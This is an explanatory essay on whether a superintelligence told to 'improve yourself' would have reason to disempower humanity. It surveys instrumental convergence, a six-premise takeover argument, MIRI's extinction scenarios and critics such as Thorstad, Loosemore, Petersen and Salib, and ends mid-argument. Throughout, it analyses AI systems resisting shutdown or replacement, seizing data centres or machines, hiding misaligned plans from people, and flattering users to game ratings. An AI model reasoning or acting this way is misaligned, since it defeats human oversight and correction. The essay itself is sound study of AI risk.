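# Would a superintelligence told to improve itself have reason to disempower humanity?

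## The question and the argument behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different aims would pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and getting more resources. Since about 2008, writers on AI safety have used it to argue that a very capable AI system could take power from people even if nobody gave it a harmful aim. The argument is easier to examine in a single case, where someone gives a superintelligent system only the instruction "improve yourself". Would the system have reason to disempower humanity, even though the instruction does not mention people?

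That question is about rational choice, or which acts would serve a given goal. People often confuse it with the question of what the systems that companies actually train are likely to do. Answering that second question takes experiments as well as argument.

Human disempowerment means a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. Extinction would be one form, but people could also lose control and live on in comfort. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an outcome in which humanity survives, is well looked after, and keeps a formal right to overrule its machines but can never use it in practice.

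### Goals, intelligence and rationality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this debate much of its vocabulary. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original science to good judgement and dealing with others. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. A corporation does not qualify either, because it is too loose a group to count as an intellect and does many things worse than a single person can.

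An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difference with drivers. Drivers have many different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so an observer who doesn't know where a car is going can still reasonably guess that it will stop at a petrol station.

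"Rational" here means instrumentally rational. An agent is rational in this sense if it chooses good means to its ends, whatever the ends are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is completely indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. That man may be irrational in some fuller sense, but he could still be a superb planner. Someone who concludes that disempowering humanity would be rational for some system is therefore not recommending it, only saying that it would serve the system's goal.

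The usual way to make "good means" exact is expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome *o* a score *u(o)*, and rates each available act *a* by adding up the scores, each weighted by its probability if the agent does *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u(o)*

An expected-utility maximiser chooses the act whose possible outcomes have the highest total value, weighted by probability. It would choose a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, over a certain outcome worth 8, because the first has an expected value of 9. Tarsney (2025) adopts this model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and grants that it is a substantive assumption, though about how an agent handles its goals rather than what they are. Whether a superintelligence would have to be an expected-utility maximiser is a separate dispute.

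Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might not see through a silly or narrow goal and find a better one. The reasoning is that a search for effective plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. A highly capable mind could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

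Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. Complicated motives take memory, so a very simple mind could not hold them, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

### From Good to Bostrom

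The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that improve themselves before any of this vocabulary existed. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. He thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. To get around this attachment to its own existence, he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. The danger he had in mind was conflict between rival machines, and he proposed that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations.

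Three years later, Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was on the whole in favour, and the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached a condition, in a sentence that Gizmodo has reprinted. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

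Good did not say why a machine might fail to be docile. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, offered a reason in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), where he derived four tendencies from self-improvement: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He gave a longer list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. There he called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro was telling designers what they would have to work against, and he thought careful design could counteract these drives.

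Omohundro's standard example was a chess-playing robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, explains the reasoning. A system has a strong reason to improve itself, because making its algorithms more efficient will help it perform better from then on. But a botched change could alter its goals, and it would then behave badly, by its present standards, for the whole of its future. It therefore has reason to clarify its goals and protect them. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has reason to prevent that. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess includes no concern for people the robot might hurt in getting them. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

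Bostrom kept the idea but avoided the word "drive". He pointed out that hardly anyone has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, yet many people with very different aims in life have reason to do it. He wrote instead of convergent instrumental values, which are things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. The five he named were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership.

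Omohundro and Bostrom both list self-improvement as a means to other goals. A chess robot, for example, would get smarter in order to win at chess. Bostrom is explicit that self-improvement is worth pursuing only while it helps. An agent with access to good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly only in special cases, above all when its goals are close to unlimited and it stands to become the first superintelligence.

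Self-improvement is usually a means to other goals, but for a system told to improve itself, it is the goal. The remaining question is whether the other items on the lists, especially survival and resources, would help with self-improvement as they would with chess. Yudkowsky and Soares touch on the same distinction between means and end in *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that a future system might well come to value being larger or smarter for its own sake, but that it would seek improvement in any case, because a better mind finds better solutions to all its other problems.

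### The argument in six premises

Applied to the single instruction, the argument goes like this:

1. The instruction gives the system a definite goal.
2. The system chooses its acts by how well they serve that goal.
3. Continued running and more resources serve the goal.
4. People can switch the system off, alter it, or compete with it for resources.
5. Removing that obstacle is worth its cost and risk.
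6. The system would go far enough in removing it to disempower humanity.

Nothing on the list mentions malice or any other feeling. The argument implicitly relies on orthogonality, which allows that a system could be superintelligent and have a goal that doesn't include human welfare. Premise 3 is instrumental convergence, narrowed from "almost any goal" to self-improvement. Premise 4 is mostly about people, who own the data centres and can build other machines. People also take up room and energy that the system could use. Bostrom makes both points in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

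Premise 5 moves the argument from what would be useful to what the system would choose to do. An obstacle gives an agent a reason to act, but the agent can usually act in several ways. Clark lists removing the people who hold the override, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them, and influencing them. On Clark's account, the choice depends on how the system itself compares the drawbacks of each option. The premise also depends heavily on the system being superintelligent, because an attempt to seize control that would probably fail is seldom worth the risk. Premise 6 concerns how much power the system would take. It might take only enough to make its own shutdown unlikely, for example, and leave people in charge of nearly everything else.

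A better-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out in order to attack it. Carlsmith's version also has six steps, but it is a forecast for the years up to 2070. In this forecast, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents, which have the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, and this will be an existential catastrophe. The argument about "improve yourself" is narrower because it assumes that the superintelligence exists and concerns only what it would have reason to do.

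### MIRI's statement of the case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for this conclusion more forcefully than any other organisation. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For most of its history it did technical research, but in 2023 it moved much of its effort into explaining the danger to the public and policymakers. MIRI's fullest short statement of its case is *The Problem*, which it published in December 2024 and revised a year later.

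MIRI starts from goal-oriented behaviour, by which it means only that a system keeps pushing the world towards a particular long-term result. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on a chessboard. Whenever an opponent blocks its plan, it looks for another way to win. MIRI expects any superintelligence to behave like this in the world at large, because it regards solving problems over long stretches of time as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. The persistence that makes a system useful on a long project then applies to people who are in the way as well. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the path is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person who tries to shut the system down or to change its goal, since a system with a new goal would no longer be working towards the old one.

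MIRI describes three ways this could lead to human extinction. A superintelligence could take the air, water, food and sunlight that people depend on, because their matter and energy would be useful for almost any other purpose. It could also treat people as potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if it did not regard people as a threat, it might build up industry so fast that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response. MIRI recommends a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

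But on premise 1, MIRI's case differs from the argument above. That argument supposes that the instruction becomes the system's goal, which MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to arrange. MIRI separates picking the right goal ("outer alignment") from getting any chosen goal into the system at all ("inner alignment"), and considers the second problem more basic. It compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. Similarly, a system trained to improve itself would probably end up pursuing something else that had gone along with self-improvement during training. MIRI therefore thinks the danger does not depend on the instruction, because nearly any goal that training might leave behind would lead to the same conflict over resources and control.

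Even some readers who share MIRI's worry objected to its text *The Problem*. In a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, one commenter complained that it relies on a very fast jump from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones. The commenter thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if that jump took three years. This objection bears more on whether people would have time to prepare than on what a superintelligence would have reason to do.

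### What critics deny

Other critics dispute the reasoning itself, and together they have challenged all six premises. Thorstad, arguing against the claim that the instruction supplies a definite goal, denies that a superintelligence would interpret a loosely worded request so literally that the result is disastrous, since today's language models already understand what people mean by such requests. Tarsney models agents as expected-utility maximisers in his own proofs but doubts the standard argument that any sufficiently optimised system must behave like one. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doesn't think we can safely predict that an agent will try to survive. In a passage that Clark quotes, Gallow gives no better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires would make choices that promote its survival. Clark defends most of the argument but denies that human control is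 an obstacle for every agent, because one that is unsure what its goal should be can have good reason to defer to people.

Thorstad denies that removing the obstacle would be worth it just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also denies that anyone has shown that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that they would seek some power. Arepo (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, makes the broadest objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubting that the central concept has ever been defined clearly enough to predict anything.

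## What a vague goal leaves open

The argument's first premise is that the instruction "improve yourself" gives the system a definite goal. But an expected-utility maximiser needs a score for every outcome, and the instruction doesn't supply one. Critics often call such a goal vague, but "vague" can refer to several different faults, which don't all have the same consequences.

### Four faults

In the strict sense, a goal is vague if it has borderline cases. If the goal is to serve soup hot, 80°C counts and 20°C doesn't, but for some temperatures in between there may be no right answer. A goal is ambiguous if its wording has more than one meaning. "Wait for me at the bank" could refer to a riverside or a financial institution, and learning which one is meant resolves the ambiguity. A goal is underspecified if its meaning is clear enough but it lacks information needed to rank outcomes. "Book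 us a table" is underspecified because nobody can work out the day or the number of guests from the words alone.

A goal can be exact and still be the wrong one. The essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events score well on a function set by its user. As a safeguard, the machine has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. When a user's wish goes wrong and they reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them first. This outcome scores very well because the button was never pressed, but the user wanted to avoid regret, and an unpressed button was only a sign of that.

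"Improve yourself" is vague about how small a gain counts, and ambiguous between becoming more capable and becoming a better character. Its main fault is underspecification. It leaves out at least six things:

- a measure, meaning what should get better (speed, accuracy, range of skills, honesty)
- a baseline, such as the system as it is today or the best of its rivals
- a ceiling, above which further improvement is worth nothing
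- a deadline
- the permitted means, for instance whether the system may copy itself onto machines that it doesn't own
- what counts as "self", which might be one running program, all its copies, or a successor that it designs

An instruction to improve itself leaves open how the system should score gains in capability, and the scoring rule can reverse its choice. Suppose it can either tune its own code, for a certain 5% gain, or raid a data centre, with an even chance of a 900% gain and an even chance that people switch it off with no gain. If any improvement over today scores 1, tuning has an expected score of 1 and the raid 0.5, so the system tunes its code. If the score is the percentage gain, tuning has an expected score of 5 and the raid 450, so it raids the data centre.

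### Can a vague goal guide anything?

Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of MIRI's ideas in online debates, based an objection on this. He argued that a system needs a specific goal both to work out which actions would be useful and to judge whether a change to itself was an improvement. A chess program can do both because chess defines checkmate. Kruel questioned why a system would work at all, let alone outwit everybody on Earth, if its goal were too vague for it to tell success from failure.

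Anyone who predicts that a system told to "improve yourself" would end up seizing data centres has added unstated assumptions to the instruction, namely that the system should improve as much as possible, without end, and by any means that work. The prediction follows from those additions. Someone who instead assumed a modest ceiling and a short deadline could just as well predict that the system would tidy up its code and stop.

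This seems logically right. Nobody can derive the disempowerment of humanity from two words, so premise 1 is false as it stands. But that is a poor reason to feel safe. If the goal is too vague to guide anything, the system does nothing useful, and its developers will presumably keep changing it until it does. Once the system acts effectively, something must have settled the measure, the ceiling and the rest well enough for it to prefer one act to another. Some of Kruel's opponents went further and defined a system's goals as whatever outcomes it tends to produce, so that no working system could have a vague goal. That definition is too broad, since it would give a volcano goals, but the reply to Kruel doesn't need it.

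People often act on vague goals such as "get fit" without making them exact. A system might do something similar by keeping several versions of its goal and acting only where they all agree. In the data-centre example, this does little to prevent the raid. Both ways of scoring rank the tune-up and the raid above doing nothing, though they disagree about which of the two is better. The rule would exclude the raid only if some version of the goal counted theft against it, and then something would already have specified which means are permitted.

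Context, background knowledge or training could fill such gaps. Context works well between people. An employee whose manager says "improve yourself" after a poor review signs up for a course and does not consider blackmailing the examiner. Training is less dependable. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned the goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Training had given the agent a definite goal that nobody had asked for. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

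### Petersen's paperclips

Even the field's stock example of a simple goal is vague. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose single final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything in reach into paperclips, including people. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls this goal "radically underspecified". He asks whether staples would count as paperclips, or a clip 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper, or one so flimsy that it snaps at first use, or one in a computer simulation.

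What counts as a paperclip affects how dangerous the machine is. If a paperclip must have a realistic chance of being useful, a machine that uses up all the paper and all the people defeats its own purpose. Petersen thinks a maximiser of useful paperclips would be considerably less threatening. Engineers can't avoid the problem by showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it, because they would still have to specify whether "like it" refers to the sample's shape, its history or even the dust on its surface.

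Petersen concludes that nobody could write a goal of any real complexity into a superintelligence in advance, so the system would have to learn its final goal. This seems impossible. An agent can learn instrumental goals by keeping the ones that serve its final goal and dropping the others. But if it revises the final goal for a reason, that reason must come from some further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change isn't learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot influence goals unless some other goal is already in place.

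Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view in ethics that practical reasoning partly consists of filling in goals that are too abstract to act on. For example, nearly everyone wants to be happy, and people spend much of their lives finding out what that would involve. The details must be coherent, meaning that they fit with one another and with the agent's beliefs about the world. A goal fails this test if it both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, or if it requires making them from a material that the agent believes doesn't exist. Petersen argues that coherence is substantive enough to guide the choice of a goal but too formal to be a goal itself. He finds the same kind of reasoning in a method that Bostrom favoured for giving a machine human values, in which the machine weights many candidate utility functions by how likely each is to be the right one.

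A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves, which is why Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals from change. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, and a shared aim connects them. Petersen extends this connection backwards to the machine's designers. A paperclip machine that designs its successors to pursue its goals would see that humans had designed it to pursue theirs, and it would settle the open questions about paperclips by asking why people wanted them. The designers' goals are also connected to other people's, so a machine looking for coherence would end up weighing everybody's goals together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

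He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically turn out ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. The backward step looks like the weakest of them. An agent has an obvious reason to look after the future selves who will carry out its goal, but no similar reason to serve whoever gave it the goal, unless serving them is already part of the goal. Humans, for example, know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, but they still use contraception.

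Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to write down in full, which need no learning. If engineers could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, and if maximising the number of those were enough to get a superintelligence going, he says that "we would still be in serious trouble". "Improve yourself" could be either kind of goal. Left in English, it is at least as open as the paperclip goal is without those specifications. But a developer who wanted to make it exact would probably use a number, such as the score on a fixed set of tests. The result would be the sort of simple goal that Petersen's argument doesn't cover, and quite possibly a misspecified one.

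### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

A superintelligence could have accurate beliefs about what people meant by an instruction and still not follow it, because whether it does depends on what it is trying to achieve. A good con artist, for example, understands exactly what the victim wants but isn't moved to provide it. People on MIRI's side of the debate use the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care" to answer a common objection to stories about runaway paperclip machines, which is that a system unable to work out what people meant wouldn't be intelligent enough to be dangerous. If the orthogonality thesis is right, extra intelligence would improve a system's beliefs about people's wishes and could leave its aims unchanged.

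Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) argues in detail against this family of stories. In one, from a MIRI question-and-answer page, a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He sides with Bill Hibbard, who had objected to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard complained that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

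Yudkowsky replied that the machine has no separate mind that reads its code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. He thought it an extremely good idea to add a component that checks the machine's goals against the programmers' intentions, but they could make mistakes in that code too. A machine that tries to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds it baffling that a machine that is supposed to consult people before it acts would operate on their brains before asking them.

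Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different checks in mind. Loosemore's is a rule that the machine must ask before it acts, while Yudkowsky's is a quantity that the machine maximizes. A system that followed the rule would never carry out the operation, but whether a superintelligence would treat anything as a rule in this sense depends on its agent structure.

Loosemore mainly argues that the stories contradict themselves. He thinks they all assume a machine that reasons with explicit logical statements, follows a goal statement, and treats its conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that any intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear edges, that its probabilities may be off, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short for lack of resources. Its programmers could tell it that a plan to drug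 the whole population must result from such an error. Loosemore says the stories work only if the machine answers that it doesn't care, which contradicts what it knows about its own fallibility. He predicts that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

A reply posted under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives a different account of Yudkowsky's view. On this account, the machine understands the protest and accepts that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake, but it carries on because nobody gave it the goal of doing what they want. It doesn't need to believe it is infallible, and could be eager for correction on every matter of fact. This answers the charge of contradiction. It also undermines the prediction that the machine would repair itself, because the machine would need a motive to redesign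 itself and has only the motives it started with.

Other parts of Loosemore's paper are more convincing. He describes an alternative kind of machine that makes decisions by balancing many weak constraints at once, so that no single statement of its goal can override everything else. As working examples at human level, he cites the roughly seven billion people then alive, and he counts no examples of the logical kind. Today's language models are neural networks, which puts them nearer to his preferred design. In such a system, a reluctance to hurt people could be among the constraints from the start, and the latest instruction would be just one more. The system could still have bad constraints, as many people do. But Loosemore does show that the genie stories depend on a particular design, which is a useful result, though weaker than the incoherence he claimed.

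An apparently easy fix is to make "do what we mean" the goal of a genie that knows what people mean. Defenders of the slogan used to answer that programmers have to write the goal at the outset, when the system is too crude to grasp what "what we mean" refers to, and that by the time it can, it will be acting on whatever they actually wrote. Language models have largely reversed that order. Developers first train a network on enormous quantities of text, from which it learns a great deal about what people mean, and only afterwards train it to act as an assistant. The goal can therefore refer to a concept the system already has. The remaining problem, which MIRI calls inner alignment, is that training might give the system a different motive, such as winning approval from whoever grades its answers.

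### Curing cancer as quickly as possible

Much of this dispute now concerns an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a 2019 passage that Thorstad quotes, people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer, ideally as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the whole biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

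The request "cure cancer quickly" is underspecified because it doesn't mention the permitted means, but any listener with ordinary sense can supply them. If engineers install the same words as a system's literal objective, the objective is misspecified, because ordinary sense then plays no part in determining which means are permitted.

Thorstad thinks Russell's story depends on the installed objective, and he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would have to receive its goals in such a primitive form. He tried the case on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that he calls far from the best and that is now several generations old. He asked what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed a range of sensible strategies. When asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up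 the research, it answered no, explaining that its "goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

Thorstad draws here on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who in 2023 defended the safety of agents that take their goals in ordinary language. He reports their argument that language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a poorly worded goal. Older and simpler systems lacked this understanding. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

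Developers now explicitly ask for this sort of reading. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". They should also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text includes a chain of command, which explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. It also has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. A model that followed this guidance would treat "improve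 yourself" as a request from a particular person, and would look to that person's situation to work out how to measure improvement, where to stop and which means are allowed.

OpenAI is also wary of giving its models very large goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal rather than one for its models to pursue autonomously.

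Guidance of this kind describes how a company hopes its models will behave. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a similar document, and its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) likewise warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to that document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's text have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An open-ended instruction to a superintelligence, such as to improve itself, would be a difficult case.

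### What a model's answer shows about its motives

Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is good evidence that the model has some grasp of why people would object to the tumours. It is also an example of how a gap in a goal gets filled. Thorstad had stipulated that curing cancer was the sole aim, and the model answered with a different one, ending suffering and saving lives, which presumably came from its training. Most people would welcome that substitution, but the instruction didn't determine it.

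The exchange is much weaker evidence of what the model would be moved to do. Thorstad's question about infecting everybody more or less gave away the right answer. His opening question was a better test, because the model had to come up with its own plans and none of them was monstrous. But a system with bad motives and enough sense to hide them would have given the same answers to both questions. Thorstad grants something close to this when he discusses how hard misaligned goals are to detect, noting that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by telling people its plans. If a well-motivated system would give the reassuring answer 99 times out of 100 and a shrewd, badly motivated one 98 times, hearing that answer barely changes the odds of which system gave it.

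The answer is stronger evidence of how the model would act if the model is too limited to keep up a pretence, as GPT-4o probably was. It is also evidence because an agent built on a language model chooses its actions by generating text, using the same network that answers questions. What the model says about tumours therefore both describes its behaviour and is a small sample of it. But the sample comes from a chat about an imaginary case, in which the model had no tools and no task to finish. It might act differently in a real one, just as people who say they would hand in a lost wallet don't always do so when they find one.

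## Self-improvement as a final goal

The instruction "improve yourself" is incomplete, and different ways of completing it give a system very different reasons for action. The table compares five readings, assuming in each case that the system really has the goal described and does whatever serves it best.

| Reading of "improve yourself" | Resources | People | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed score on a set test | Enough computing power to pass | In the way only if they might interrupt before the test | After passing |
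| Raise capability without limit | As much as it can get | In the way, since they can switch it off, ration its hardware or build a rival | Never |
| Become better at serving the user | Whatever the user will provide | The user's corrections show it what to improve | When the user is satisfied |
| Become morally better | Whatever it can get without wronging anyone | It treats them as its idea of morality requires | Perhaps never, but further progress may need no more resources |
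| Improve by a measure it may choose | Almost none, if it picks an easy measure | Mostly irrelevant | Almost at once |

Human control is an obstacle in nearly all circumstances only if the system's goal is unlimited capability. A system that aims for a fixed test score has no reason to oppose people who leave it alone until the test, although it may be willing to steal the answers.

If improving itself means serving its user better, a system should welcome correction, because the user's complaints are the best available evidence of what better service would be. But this depends on how the developers measure service. If they use user ratings, the system might raise its score more easily by flattering or manipulating people than by helping them. This interpretation also protects only the user, so a system that got better at carrying out a dictator's wishes would be worse for everyone else.

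Even a system told to "become morally better" has to start from some idea of what "better" means. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI able to rewrite itself will correct whatever it currently regards as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined does not usually become kinder. Some people do grow kinder as they grow wiser, but Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the mixture of motives that humans start with, which an AI would lack by default. A system that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care whether it ever starts to. A system with roughly decent standards could do much better. But if it became convinced that people were running the world very badly and that a good agent would stop them, human control of the world would be an obstacle to its moral improvement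 too.

If a system told to improve itself can choose its own measure of improvement, it can succeed by choosing something trivial, such as having printed the word "better" once. Nothing in the instruction makes this a worse choice than mathematical ability. A system that preferred a hard measure would, as in Hume's dilemma, already have some further goal. Even an easy measure can leave reasons for concern. If the system adds up its score for as long as it runs, it has a reason to keep running, and if the measure is a number with no ceiling, it could use more memory to store a larger one. In the simplest case, though, the system prints the word and its task is complete, and its developers resume work on it.

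### Is a goal with a limit safe?

The fixed test score is a goal that can be completed, but Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this doesn't make a goal safe. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, restates the argument with a million paperclips. An agent that reasons in probabilities can't rule out a miscount, so it makes more paperclips in case it is short. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil it, so the agent puts its resources into counting instead, and its search for better ways to count could end up consuming everything.

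The same reasoning applies to the test. Suppose that passing is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and that the system appears to have passed but sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that it misread the result. Checking can't change the result, but a system that finds a mistake can sit the test again. Checking and resitting could therefore add up to 0.001 to its expected score, while stopping adds nothing. When it runs out of checks it can do on its own machines, it has a reason to get more machines. Even a reckless attempt to seize them might look worthwhile, because a system that has almost certainly already passed loses very little if people catch it and switch it off.

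This argument applies only to a system that maximises its expected score, however tiny the differences, and whose goal includes no penalty for effort, resources or risk. An agent that settles for "good enough" would stop, and so would a maximiser with a small penalty in its goal. For example, if taking over someone else's machine lowered the score by 0.002, that loss would outweigh the 0.001 at most that the system could gain by checking. The same penalty would not stop a system seeking unlimited capability, because its possible gains would exceed any fixed penalty.

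A limit is therefore useful because it lets a small penalty determine what the system does. The developers would still have to define the penalty so that the system couldn't avoid it by renting the machine under a false name or persuading the owner to give it away. Gans considers another approach, in which the system completely trusts a person to judge whether the job is done. He thinks this might work but doubts that perfect trust is possible when the system is more powerful than the judge.

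### Which self should it improve?

The goal of a system told to improve itself refers to the system, so whether it meets the goal depends on what counts as the same system. If it designs a better model, trains it from scratch and hands all its work over to that model, it may have improved itself or only built its replacement. A goal of making paperclips need not raise this problem, because it can be met no matter which machine makes them.

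On a strict view, the "self" in self-improvement is the program that is running now. That program can improve itself by tuning its code or moving to faster chips. A new model is a different system, so building one is no more self-improvement than training a pupil is for a teacher. A system that took this view would have a strong reason to resist being replaced, even by its developer's next ordinary release.

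On a looser view, the self is a line of models, much as a football club remains the same club when its players change. The old version then loses nothing by shutting down in favour of a better one. If the line includes models that people build, developers who retire the system and release an upgrade are doing what the system was told to do, and human control would be the way it gets improved.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, sets such puzzles aside in a footnote to *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He thinks that what matters to an agent deciding whether to change is whether its goals would survive. This works well for a goal like making paperclips, which a copy would share. But if a system with the goal "improve yourself" makes a copy, the copy's goal is to improve the copy, not the original. Salib makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to maximise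 the amount of metal it bends itself, since a copy of that machine would compete with it. He expects goals of this kind to be common because training usually has to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little.

On the strict view, where "self" means a single copy, a system that made a thousand copies of itself would have a thousand rivals for the same hardware, because each would seek its own improvement. The copies could work together if "self" covered all of them.

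### Why a system might fear its successor

Self-improvement is usually listed as a convergent instrumental goal, but Salib argues that most systems capable of it would have good reason not to improve themselves. He accepts the standard argument for AI risk and applies it to AI systems themselves. If people should fear a more capable system whose goals they can't control, then a system should fear a more capable successor. He uses words like "fear" metaphorically and assumes only that systems act as if they had such attitudes.

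Suppose a paperclip machine builds a more capable machine and gives it the goal of collecting steel. The successor may start by dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. If the successor instead gets a copy of its maker's goal, and that goal counts only the paperclips a machine makes itself, the two are competitors. The maker could try to tie both machines to one shared scoring function, stored in one place, so that their scores always rise and fall together.

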